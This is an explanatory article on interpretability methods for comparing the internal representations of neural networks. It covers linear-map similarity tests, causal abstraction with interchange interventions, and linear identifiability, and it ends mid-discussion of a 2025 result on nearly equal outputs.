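# Does a linear map between two networks' internal representations show that they share a computation?

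## What does a linear-map test measure?

To run a linear-map test, a researcher gives two neural networks the same inputs, records the numbers each network produces at some intermediate stage, and measures how well a linear function turns one set of numbers into the other. Neuroscientists use the same tests on brain recordings. AI researchers usually use them to find out whether separately trained networks perform the same computation, and they often take a close match to mean that the networks do. How strongly a match supports that conclusion depends on what the test computes, which varies from test to test.

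A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list, and each position in the list is one unit. A layer's activation for a given input is the list it holds while the network processes that input (much of the literature says "hidden state"). The later layers make up the readout, which turns the activation into an output, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word.

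Suppose we compare two image classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 photographs, using a layer that has 512 units in A and 256 in B. A's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per photograph and one column per unit, so $X$ is 1,000 by 512. B's activations form a matrix $Y$ in the same way, which is 1,000 by 256. Each matrix is that layer's representation of the photographs. A linear map from A to B is a 512 by 256 matrix $W$ that predicts each unit in B as a weighted sum of the units in A. Some methods also add a constant to each prediction. Subtracting every unit's average beforehand has the same effect, and the formulas below assume that step.

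### The main tests

Least-squares regression picks the $W$ with the smallest squared error and reports R², the share of the variance in B's activations that the map predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. A perfect fit scores 1, and a map that does no better than guessing each unit's average scores 0. R² cannot be negative on the inputs used for the fit, but it can be on new inputs. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, mention earlier maps between language models that scored below 0 when researchers fitted them on one domain and tested them on another. In *SharedSAE* (2026), a ridge map (regression with a penalty on large weights) between the activations of different language models explained 0.61 of the variance on average. The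 score from A to B generally differs from the score from B to A, so some researchers fit both directions and combine the scores.

Neuroscientists call the regression test linear predictivity. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran it alongside the other tests on 35 vision models. They scored it by the average correlation between the units' predicted and actual activations on images not used in the fit.

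Orthogonal Procrustes allows much less freedom. The map has to be a rotation or a reflection, a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, so it preserves every distance and angle among the activations. The score is the smallest distance such a map can leave between the two sets of activations, $\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert$, so 0 is a perfect match. When the two layers differ in size, Wu and colleagues pad the smaller one with zeros. The version in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) also allows a single scaling factor.

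Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller layer. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. A common variant, SVCCA, first removes the directions in which the activations vary little.

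Two other tests fit no map. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists how far apart every pair of inputs lies in A's activations, does the same for B, and correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, compares dot products between inputs where RSA compares dissimilarities, and it boils down to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

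According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), one limitation of scores such as CKA is that they don't provide a way to convert one network's activations into the other's. These scores still belong with the linear-map tests because Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* that two networks have identical tables of dot products exactly when their activations are rotations or reflections of one shared set. A CKA of 1 therefore means that a rotation or reflection, together with a change of overall scale, maps A onto B.

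Stitching feeds A's activations through a fitted map into B's readout and measures how well the combined network performs B's task. The result depends on that task and on the direction of stitching. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) notes that A may stitch into B even when B does not stitch into A.

### Which differences leave the score alone

A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation leaves the score where it was. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of some thirty measures, stress that the choice of invariance is a choice about which representations to count as equivalent. CCA is invariant to any invertible matrix on either side. CKA is invariant to rotation and to uniform scaling, and to nothing much looser than that. Plain Procrustes tolerates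 rotation only. With RSA it depends on how one measures dissimilarity: Euclidean distance survives a rotation, whereas the correlation between two activation patterns, which was the original choice in neuroscience, in general does not. (Wu and colleagues use correlation and describe their RSA as rotation-invariant, which is looser than the survey's account.)

In an example small enough to work by hand, network A has two units and receives four inputs. Its activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. We can compare it with three candidates for network B.

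- A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), which gives (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1).
- An enlargement multiplies every number by 3.
- A stretch multiplies only the second unit by 3, which gives (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3).

After the quarter turn, the first units of A and B have a correlation of exactly 0, and so do the second units. Comparing the networks unit by unit, in order, would therefore show no similarity, even though the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) maps one network's representation exactly onto the other's.

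| Test | Quarter turn | Enlargement | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes, remaining distance (0 is perfect) | 0 | 5.66 | 4 |
| Procrustes with a scaling factor, R² | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

The tests give different results for the stretch. For CKA, $X^\top Y$ has 4 and 12 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 16 + 144 = 160. The denominator is √32 × √1312, or about 204.9, which gives a CKA of 0.78. For RSA, the first input was at distance 2 from both the second and the third. The stretch turns the square into a rectangle, so the first input is now 6 from one and still 2 from the other. Regression and CCA are unaffected, because a matrix that divides the second unit by 3 undoes the stretch.

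The row of 1s for regression is a little misleading, because regression is invariant to invertible matrices only on the predicting side. Suppose B has two units of equal variance, one that A predicts perfectly and one that A cannot predict at all. R² is then 0.5. Tripling the predictable unit's activations raises R² to 0.9, even though A predicts each unit as well as before, because that unit now carries nine tenths of the variance.

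One reason to count the stretched network as the same as A, as the tolerant tests do, is that its readout could divide the second unit by 3 before doing anything else. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that scale carries information, because training responds to such stretches and networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions from networks that agree only in their lowest-variance ones.

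### From a good fit to a claim about computation

Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten copies of a deeper network, ResNet18, on each of two image datasets. For every layer, they fitted one shared set of activations, plus a rotation-like matrix for each network. At the last layer of the small networks, this accounted for 91% of the variance on one dataset and 89% on the other, using images excluded from the fit. They interpreted this as one underlying representation, rotated differently in each network. Because the alignment worked layer after layer, they also saw it as "suggesting that the nonlinear transformations are similar across networks", which is a claim about what the networks do, although they had measured activations. The fit was weaker for ResNet18 and for early layers, where they suggested that the networks had room for "qualitatively different representations".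 But their method allows no stretching, so the stretched network above would also score lower, even though a linear map fits it perfectly.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, goes as far as making both steps a matter of definition. Its author worked with nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, that differed in their random starting weights. The author also had a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into a small number of features, trained on one copy. On the other copies this autoencoder mostly reconstructed the activations worse than guessing the average would. After a Procrustes rotation it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The post then proposes that two copies have learned "the same feature" if some rotation matches their activation spaces and "different features" if none does. On that definition the conclusion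 can't be wrong, but it also says nothing beyond the rotation fit itself. (A rotation matches whole spaces, too, and it is not obvious how that settles the identity of a single feature.)

More recently, researchers have tended to require more than a map that fits. Armstrong and colleagues took a direction that makes one language model refuse requests and used a ridge map to transfer it to another model. It worked there too, which they called "evidence that the mechanism corresponds". How well it worked depended heavily on which prompts they had used to fit the map, so even here the map describes the two networks on a particular set of inputs.

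We might infer from a good fit that two networks share a computation, or from a poor fit that they don't. Either inference could fail while the other holds. Both call for caution because the formulas for regression, Procrustes, CCA, CKA and RSA use only the activations $X$ and $Y$, and not the readout, which determines what a network does with its activations.

### How much a fit is worth

A good fit is evidence for a shared computation to the extent that it is more probable when the computation is shared than when it is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

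$$\frac{P(\text{good fit} \mid \text{shared computation})}{P(\text{good fit} \mid \text{no shared computation})}$$

When a pair of networks passes a test, the odds that they share a computation should be multiplied by the pass rate among pairs that share one, divided by the pass rate among pairs that don't. Suppose 95% of sharing pairs pass, but so do 80% of non-sharing pairs. The ratio is about 1.2, so a pass should move someone who started at even odds from 50% to 54%. If only 5% of non-sharing pairs passed, the ratio would be 19, and the same result would justify 95%. A report of R² = 0.9 on its own doesn't include how non-sharing pairs score, so readers can't tell from it how strong the evidence is.

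A poor fit can be informative even when a good fit is very weak evidence. In the case where 80% of non-sharing pairs pass the test, 20% of them fail, as do 5% of sharing pairs. A failure should therefore lower someone's probability that a pair shares a computation from 50% to 20%.

Some similarity scores don't change when a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score is the same for all non-degenerate activations if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 500 photographs instead of 1,000, A's 512 units would predict B's activations with an R² of 1 even if B's activations were random numbers. The ratio would then be exactly 1, but the fit would be no evidence that the networks are similar. Scoring the map on inputs it was not fitted on removes this particular problem.

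The problem is less extreme in practice, but the more flexible the map, the less a high score distinguishes one pair of models from another. Kornblith and colleagues also compared ten image networks of identical design with different random starts, checking whether each layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on how the correlations are averaged. With regression and CCA, the wrong layer often scored at least as well as the right one. Wu and colleagues found a similar ordering among their 35 models, which they grouped into families by architecture and training method. They measured the gap between average similarity within a family and average similarity across families, in units of the spread. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for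 Procrustes, 2.09 for linear predictivity and 1.02 for SVCCA.

That is suggestive, but networks from different families may still share a computation. If convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) do solve image classification in the same way, a test that barely separates them is correct. Wu and colleagues leave open whether they do.

Choosing the comparison group is difficult even in careful work. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used sentences and their translations to compare language models that had each learned a single language. CKA similarity at the last layer averaged 0.78, but fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that each was paired with an unrelated one in the other language. The drop shows that architecture and general text statistics don't produce the score by themselves,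 and it is strong evidence that both models encode something about what a sentence means. It doesn't show how often networks that compute different things would score as high, because two models could encode the same meaning, use it differently, and still score well above the shuffled baseline. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that correlational similarity is not enough to support claims about shared representation, and they also swap activations between models. A comparison group for computation would need pairs of networks that compute different things, and choosing those pairs requires a standard for when two computations are the same.

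## What would it mean for two networks to share a computation?

The claim that two networks share a computation could mean at least four things. The networks could give the same outputs on the tested inputs. They could have the same information available at some layer. They could compute the same intermediate results and use them in the same causal order. Or they could have the same mechanism in their weights. These claims are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

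Shared outputs are the easiest to check, because we only need to run both networks and compare their answers. But networks can reach the same answers by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 small transformers to carry out each one. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Four of the algorithms begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates without sorting.

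Two layers have the same information available if anything a person could work out from one layer's activations, they could also work out from the other's. Linear-map tests measure a restricted version of this, namely what a weighted sum can recover. So do linear probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some fact about the input from an activation. Neither method shows that a network uses the information, since the readout may ignore it. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a talk on the subject, lists probes among the methods that don't identify mechanisms. (The ranking is only rough because networks with the same information available can still give different outputs.)

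An algorithm's variables are its intermediate results, such as the sorted list in the example above. Two networks share variables if both compute them and if later steps depend on them in the same way. To show this, a researcher must intervene by changing the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. Sharing variables is usually the most natural reading of the claim that two networks solve a task "in the same way".

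If two networks shared a mechanism in their weights, they would carry out the same operations unit by unit, though the units might be ordered differently. Only a comparison of the weights could establish this, and the standard is too strict for most purposes. Sun and Toneva's transformers had between 2 and 6 layers, so even those that ran the same algorithm could differ in size and shape. Weights are also hard to interpret. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) says that looking at a trained network's weights "provides no insight" into whether it implements a given algorithm.

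### A circuit and a network that implements it

Causal abstraction makes the claim about variables precise. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to corresponding interventions. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, we should get the same result as if we had made the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that.

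Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a circuit of XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The circuit has four binary inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three gates:

$$B_1 = \text{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \text{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \text{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with this structure. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) also holds in the second.

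The paper also describes a small hand-built network that implements the circuit. Its first hidden layer has four units, whose activation is

$$\big(\max(0, x_1 - x_2),\ \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\ \max(0, x_3 - x_4),\ \max(0, x_4 - x_3)\big)$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, the first two units are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. So the first two units together correspond to $B_1$, which is 1 when they are equal, and the last two correspond to $B_2$ in the same way. Write $u$ for the sum of the first two units and $v$ for the sum of the last two. The readout, following the formula in *Causal Abstraction*, calculates

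$$y = \max\big(0,\ |u - v| - 0.99u - 0.99v\big)$$

and an output of $y = 0$ counts as $C = 1$.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of the activation with the value that part takes on another input, the source. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), and we swap $B_1$.

In the circuit, the base gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$. The source gives $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$, so $C = 0$. Putting the source's $B_1$ into the base makes $B_1 = B_2 = 0$, so $C = 1$. In the network, the hidden activation is (0, 0, 0, 1) for the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the source. Replacing the first two units of the base with the source's gives (1, 0, 0, 1), where $u = v = 1$. The readout then takes the larger of 0 and −1.98, so $y = 0$ and the network's answer is 1, the same as the circuit's.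 Neither input produces that answer by itself, so the network can't have matched the circuit just by repeating its answer to one of them.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 swaps of $B_1$. The hand-built network matches the circuit on all of them, so its IIA is 100%. If the base and the source were always the same input, IIA would be ordinary accuracy. When they differ, IIA can reveal failures that accuracy misses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that answers every input correctly but fails a swap.

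Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues recount that, in a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not match the circuit's variables to sets of units, but could do so after rotating the layer's activations. So a test usually includes an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that recodes the activation so that some of its coordinates hold $B_1$. The researcher recodes both activations, swaps those coordinates, and undoes the recoding:

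$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the } B_1 \text{ coordinates of } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

This means that an IIA score depends on the alignment map as well as on the network and the algorithm.

### A second circuit with the same answers

Geiger and colleagues' second circuit shows how much can depend on the map. It has the same four inputs but different intermediate variables:

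$$D_1 = \text{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad D_2 = \text{XNOR}\big(\text{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \text{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)\big), \quad C = D_2$$

$D_1$ is the same as $B_1$. $D_2$ is a single gate that takes all four inputs and produces the final answer, which $C$ copies. Nothing depends on $D_1$. The two circuits give the same output for all 16 combinations of inputs.

Suppose we treat the second circuit as the network and the first as the algorithm, and align $B_1$ with $D_1$, which always has the same value as $B_1$. Swapping $D_1$ never changes the output. In the first circuit, swapping $B_1$ flips the output whenever the base and the source have different values of $B_1$, which happens in 128 of the 256 swaps. The IIA is therefore 50%, even though $D_1$ contains exactly the right information.

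Now recode the pair $(D_1, D_2)$ as $(D_1, \text{XNOR}(D_1, D_2))$.

| $D_1$, $D_2$ | Recoded as $B_1$, $B_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No two rows have the same right-hand side, so the recoding loses no information, and applying it twice returns the original values. We now repeat the earlier swap with this recoding as the alignment map. The base has $(D_1, D_2) = (1, 0)$, which recodes to (1, 0), and the source has (0, 0), which recodes to (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of the recoded base with that of the recoded source gives (0, 0). Undoing the recoding gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so $C = 1$, which is correct. Every other swap also gives the correct answer, so the IIA is now 100%.

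Each circuit is thus an exact translation of the other, although the operations that correspond can look quite different. Forcing $B_1$ to 1 in the first circuit overrides one gate. In the second circuit we have to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also rewire $D_2$ so that it becomes the XNOR of $A_3$ and $A_4$ alone. To force $B_1$ to 0, we fix $D_1$ at 0 and make $D_2$ the opposite of that XNOR. (The paper gives the changes for 1 as the changes for 0, which looks like a slip.)

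The circuits have the same outputs, and their intermediate layers carry the same information. They also share variables if we allow any invertible function as an alignment map, but not if we allow only linear maps. Under a linear map, the new $D_2$ after a swap would be the sum of a number that depends only on the source and a number that depends only on the base, and no such sum behaves like an XNOR gate.

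Geiger and colleagues are inclined to allow every invertible recoding, at least for a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm, because any such recoding gives control in principle. For every question about what would happen if a variable in the first circuit had a different value, some operation on the second circuit gives the answer, and one can change $B_1$ without changing $B_2$. They hold this view despite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild conditions, unrestricted recodings make every network that solves a task an implementation of every algorithm for it.

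They recognise the intuition that the second circuit doesn't really run the first circuit's algorithm, but they think it concerns explanation. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces, and now sees a pair of arrows in place of the faces. If the child has a separate step for judging the second pair, and that step works for arrows, the rest of the algorithm will work as before. A child whose method resembled the second circuit would have no such step and would have to get each combination of first and second pairs right, so success with faces would be a weaker reason to expect success with arrows.

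For that kind of prediction, Geiger and colleagues want an algorithm's variables to correspond to things "native to how the system works". They think this may partly justify the usual focus on linear maps. But they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and across sets of tasks.

The minimal notion seems defensible as a definition, but it is of little use for comparing networks, because almost any two networks that solve the same task would meet it. To make a useful claim that two networks share variables, researchers have to say which alignment maps they allow and, ideally, why they allow no others.

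### An abstraction that names the wrong cause

Some difficulties remain even when the maps are restricted. In the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Jørgensen describes a model with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The model copies $X_1$ to $X_3$ and then to the output, $X_5$. It also copies $X_2$ to $X_4$, which feeds into nothing else. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal.

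The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables in which $Y_1$ determines $Y_2$ and $Y_2$ determines $Y_3$. Jørgensen aligns $Y_1$ with $X_2$, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with the output, where $X_2$ is the input that has no effect. This alignment passes because the values match on both inputs without interventions, and forcing $Y_2$ to some value has the same effect as forcing $X_3$ to it, since the output takes that value in both cases. So the chain is a valid abstraction on Jørgensen's formalisation, even though it wrongly implies that $X_2$ causes the output. The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the chain predicts 0 and the model outputs 1. Recoding did not cause this mistake, since the alignment only picks out variables that the model already has.

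One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a model that behaves identically on that set and differently on one more input. Jørgensen agreed and called this unsurprising, but said the post's point was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the inputs where all its predictions are correct. A further reply suggested adding the condition $X_1 = X_2$ to the explanation. Jørgensen accepted that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good.

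A researcher who could set the example's two inputs separately would find the error immediately, but in a large network it may be much harder to notice. If two features of a text always occur together in the test set, a researcher can't tell from swaps between those texts which feature the network relies on. Two networks could then both score an IIA of 100% with the same algorithm while relying on different features, and their outputs would differ on texts with only one of those features.

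### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva propose a definition that doesn't require working out the algorithm first. They call an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation", and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, which is small only if every network in either set is close to some network in the other.

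A claim that two networks share a computation must specify a level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, equivalence means only having the same outputs, because any two networks with the same outputs both implement the one-step algorithm that takes the input and returns the answer. The two XNOR circuits are equivalent at that level too, whatever we decide about recodings.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the Congruity test samples them. It creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a network's representation is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring closeness by how well linear maps convert the two representations into each other. If the networks share an interpretation, either result should be equally likely, and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer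 to its own variant, the score is 0.

On the permutation task, transformers built to run the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and the others. Sun and Toneva also tested two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

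Congruity can't serve as an independent check on linear-map tests, because its own measure of distance is a linear fit. The permutation transformers are more useful as a check. Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each one ran, because they had trained it to respond to interchange interventions as a hand-written program does. The transformers therefore include pairs that give nearly the same outputs but are known to compute them differently. Estimating a likelihood ratio for linear fits requires such pairs as a comparison group. It is less clear how far the results apply to networks that weren't trained to follow a particular program.

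## Why expect a shared computation to appear as a linear map?

Researchers have several largely independent reasons to compare networks through linear maps in particular. One comes from the structure of layers, another from a theorem about output probabilities, and others from comparisons of trained networks or from theories of how many good solutions a task has.

### Layers read their input through matrices

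Nearly every layer starts by multiplying the incoming activation by a matrix, so each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. The unit then adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose later layers depend on whether a sentence is a question. If a direction in activation space represents this, one unit can read it with one weighted sum. If the earlier layer instead stores it as the XOR of two units (1 when exactly one of them is on), no weighted sum recovers it, and the network needs additional units to compute it. Training should tend to produce the first arrangement because it needs fewer units.

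*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument and gives another reason to expect linearity. Many networks rescale every activation to a standard size between layers, which removes information held in its length but largely preserves its direction. The paper also gives a reason linearity might fail. When a network tracks many concepts in limited space, several may share a direction or lie along curved surfaces.

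Reading through matrices also gives a reason to ignore invertible matrices when comparing networks. Just as a readout can undo a stretch, a next layer with weights $WT^{-1}$ instead of $W$ can undo any invertible matrix $T$ applied to the activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that transformers have this freedom built in. An attention layer sets how much each word draws on every other word by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function while their queries differ by any invertible matrix. (The rotary position encoding in many language models narrows this freedom without removing it.)

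Activations can't be rotated freely everywhere in a network. Just after a ReLU they are never negative, and most rotations would make some of them negative, so no ReLU layer could produce the rotated activations.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between linearly represented and linearly accessible features. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. They are linearly accessible if each value can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). An input with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 has the activation (5, 3). The first entry minus the second gives the cat value, and the second entry alone gives the happy value, so both features are linearly accessible even though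 their vectors are not at right angles.

Let $z$ be a list of values for features that two networks, A and B, have in common. If the features are linearly accessible in A's activation $h_A$, there is a matrix $P$ with $z = Ph_A$. If B's activation $h_B$ represents those features linearly and contains nothing else, there is a matrix $N$ with $h_B = Nz$. Then $h_B = NPh_A$, so a linear map from A to B fits perfectly. This derivation doesn't depend on what either network does with the features, so it supports a claim about available information, not about shared variables.

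### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that features correspond to directions. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022, in the form "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. They distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

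The evidence goes back to word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". This early evidence was uneven, since one set of embeddings, GloVe, gave the right answer for 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Whether a feature looks linear can therefore depend on how the researcher defines it.

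Lee and colleagues also list more recent successes, including directions for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy in language models from Alibaba and Meta. But in 2025, Merullo and colleagues found directions only for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, and not for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Networks trained on different text could therefore differ in which relations they encode linearly, which would complicate comparisons between them.

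A perfect linear map between networks would require something close to the strong form to be true, and few specialists still defend that form. Lee and colleagues cite several counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form is hard to refute, but it doesn't predict how high R² should be. Both forms also describe one network at a time, so they could be true of A and of B even if the two had few features in common.

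The hypothesis helps in choosing a test. Yao and colleagues call it a family of claims, because some researchers treat a feature as a vector to add to an activation and others treat it as a probe that reads a value off. If an invertible matrix $T$ recodes the activations, the added vector $v$ becomes $Tv$ and the probe $w$ becomes $(T^{-1})^\top w$. Both still work, although the angles between features may change completely. So the hypothesis predicts at most a match up to an invertible matrix, which regression and CCA look for. A low Procrustes or CKA score wouldn't count against the hypothesis.

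Researchers have also derived linear features mathematically from the way language models are trained. According to Lee and colleagues, the main derivations apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activation into probabilities, and other researchers overreach when they cite them for earlier layers. The theorem most directly relevant to linear maps between networks also applies only to that layer.

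### Equal outputs force a linear map at the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models whose output probabilities have the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of $M$ last-layer activations for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ weights for label $y$. Standard image classifiers and language models have this form. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token (a word or part of a word).

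Suppose two such models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give the same probability to every label on every input. Suppose also that there are $M$ pairs of labels whose differences $g(y_A) - g(y_B)$ are linearly independent, and that the same holds for $g'$. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least $M + 1$ labels. The theorem then states that

$$f'(x) = L f(x)$$

for a single invertible matrix $L$ that works for all inputs.

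The proof is short. Dividing the probability of one label by that of another cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log p(y_A \mid x) - \log p(y_B \mid x) = \big(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand side must be too. If $G$ and $G'$ are the matrices whose columns are the $M$ differences for the first and second models, then $G'^\top f'(x) = G^\top f(x)$. Since $G'$ is invertible, $f'(x) = Lf(x)$, where $L = (G'^\top)^{-1}G^\top$. $L$ doesn't depend on the input $x$, because the weights depend only on the labels.

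For example, suppose $M = 2$ and there are three labels. The first model has label weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). If an input has the activation (2, 3) in the first model, the log-probabilities of the second and third labels exceed that of the first by 2 and 3. The second model matches these differences only if $2f'_1 = 2$ and $f'_1 + f'_2 = 3$, so its activation must be (1, 2). In general, $f'_1 = f_1/2$ and $f'_2 = f_2 - f_1/2$, which is a linear map.

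Language models easily satisfy the diversity condition. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its last-layer activations have 768 dimensions. A classifier with 10 labels and 512 units in its last layer doesn't satisfy the condition, because the differences between its label weights span at most 9 dimensions. Its activations can vary in the other 503 without changing the output.

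*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a corollary about linear features, an "all-or-none" theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with a given output distribution or in none of them. This follows directly when $f' = Lf$, because multiplying any probe that works on $f$ by the inverse transpose of $L$ gives a probe that works on $f'$.

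Roeder and colleagues checked how closely real models match the theorem's idealised setting. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured SVCCA between every pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. In separate experiments with image models, similarity rose with the amount of training data and with network width.

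A last-layer map, however, is very weak evidence of a shared computation. The theorem holds however $f$, the whole network up to the last layer, computes its values. Suppose two of Sun and Toneva's transformers for checking permutations, one that sorts the list and one that looks for duplicates, gave exactly the same probabilities. With only two labels, the readout uses a single direction, and the two last layers would match exactly along it. That match would follow from the equal probabilities, so it would give no evidence about whether both networks sort the list. Pairs of networks with equal outputs and enough labels pass the last-layer test whether or not they share intermediate steps, so the likelihood ratio among such pairs is 1.

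### Nearly equal outputs do not

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask whether the theorem survives when the outputs are only close. They first measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

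and is 0 only if the models agree completely. They prove that it can be as small as one likes while the last-layer representations remain far from any linear relation.

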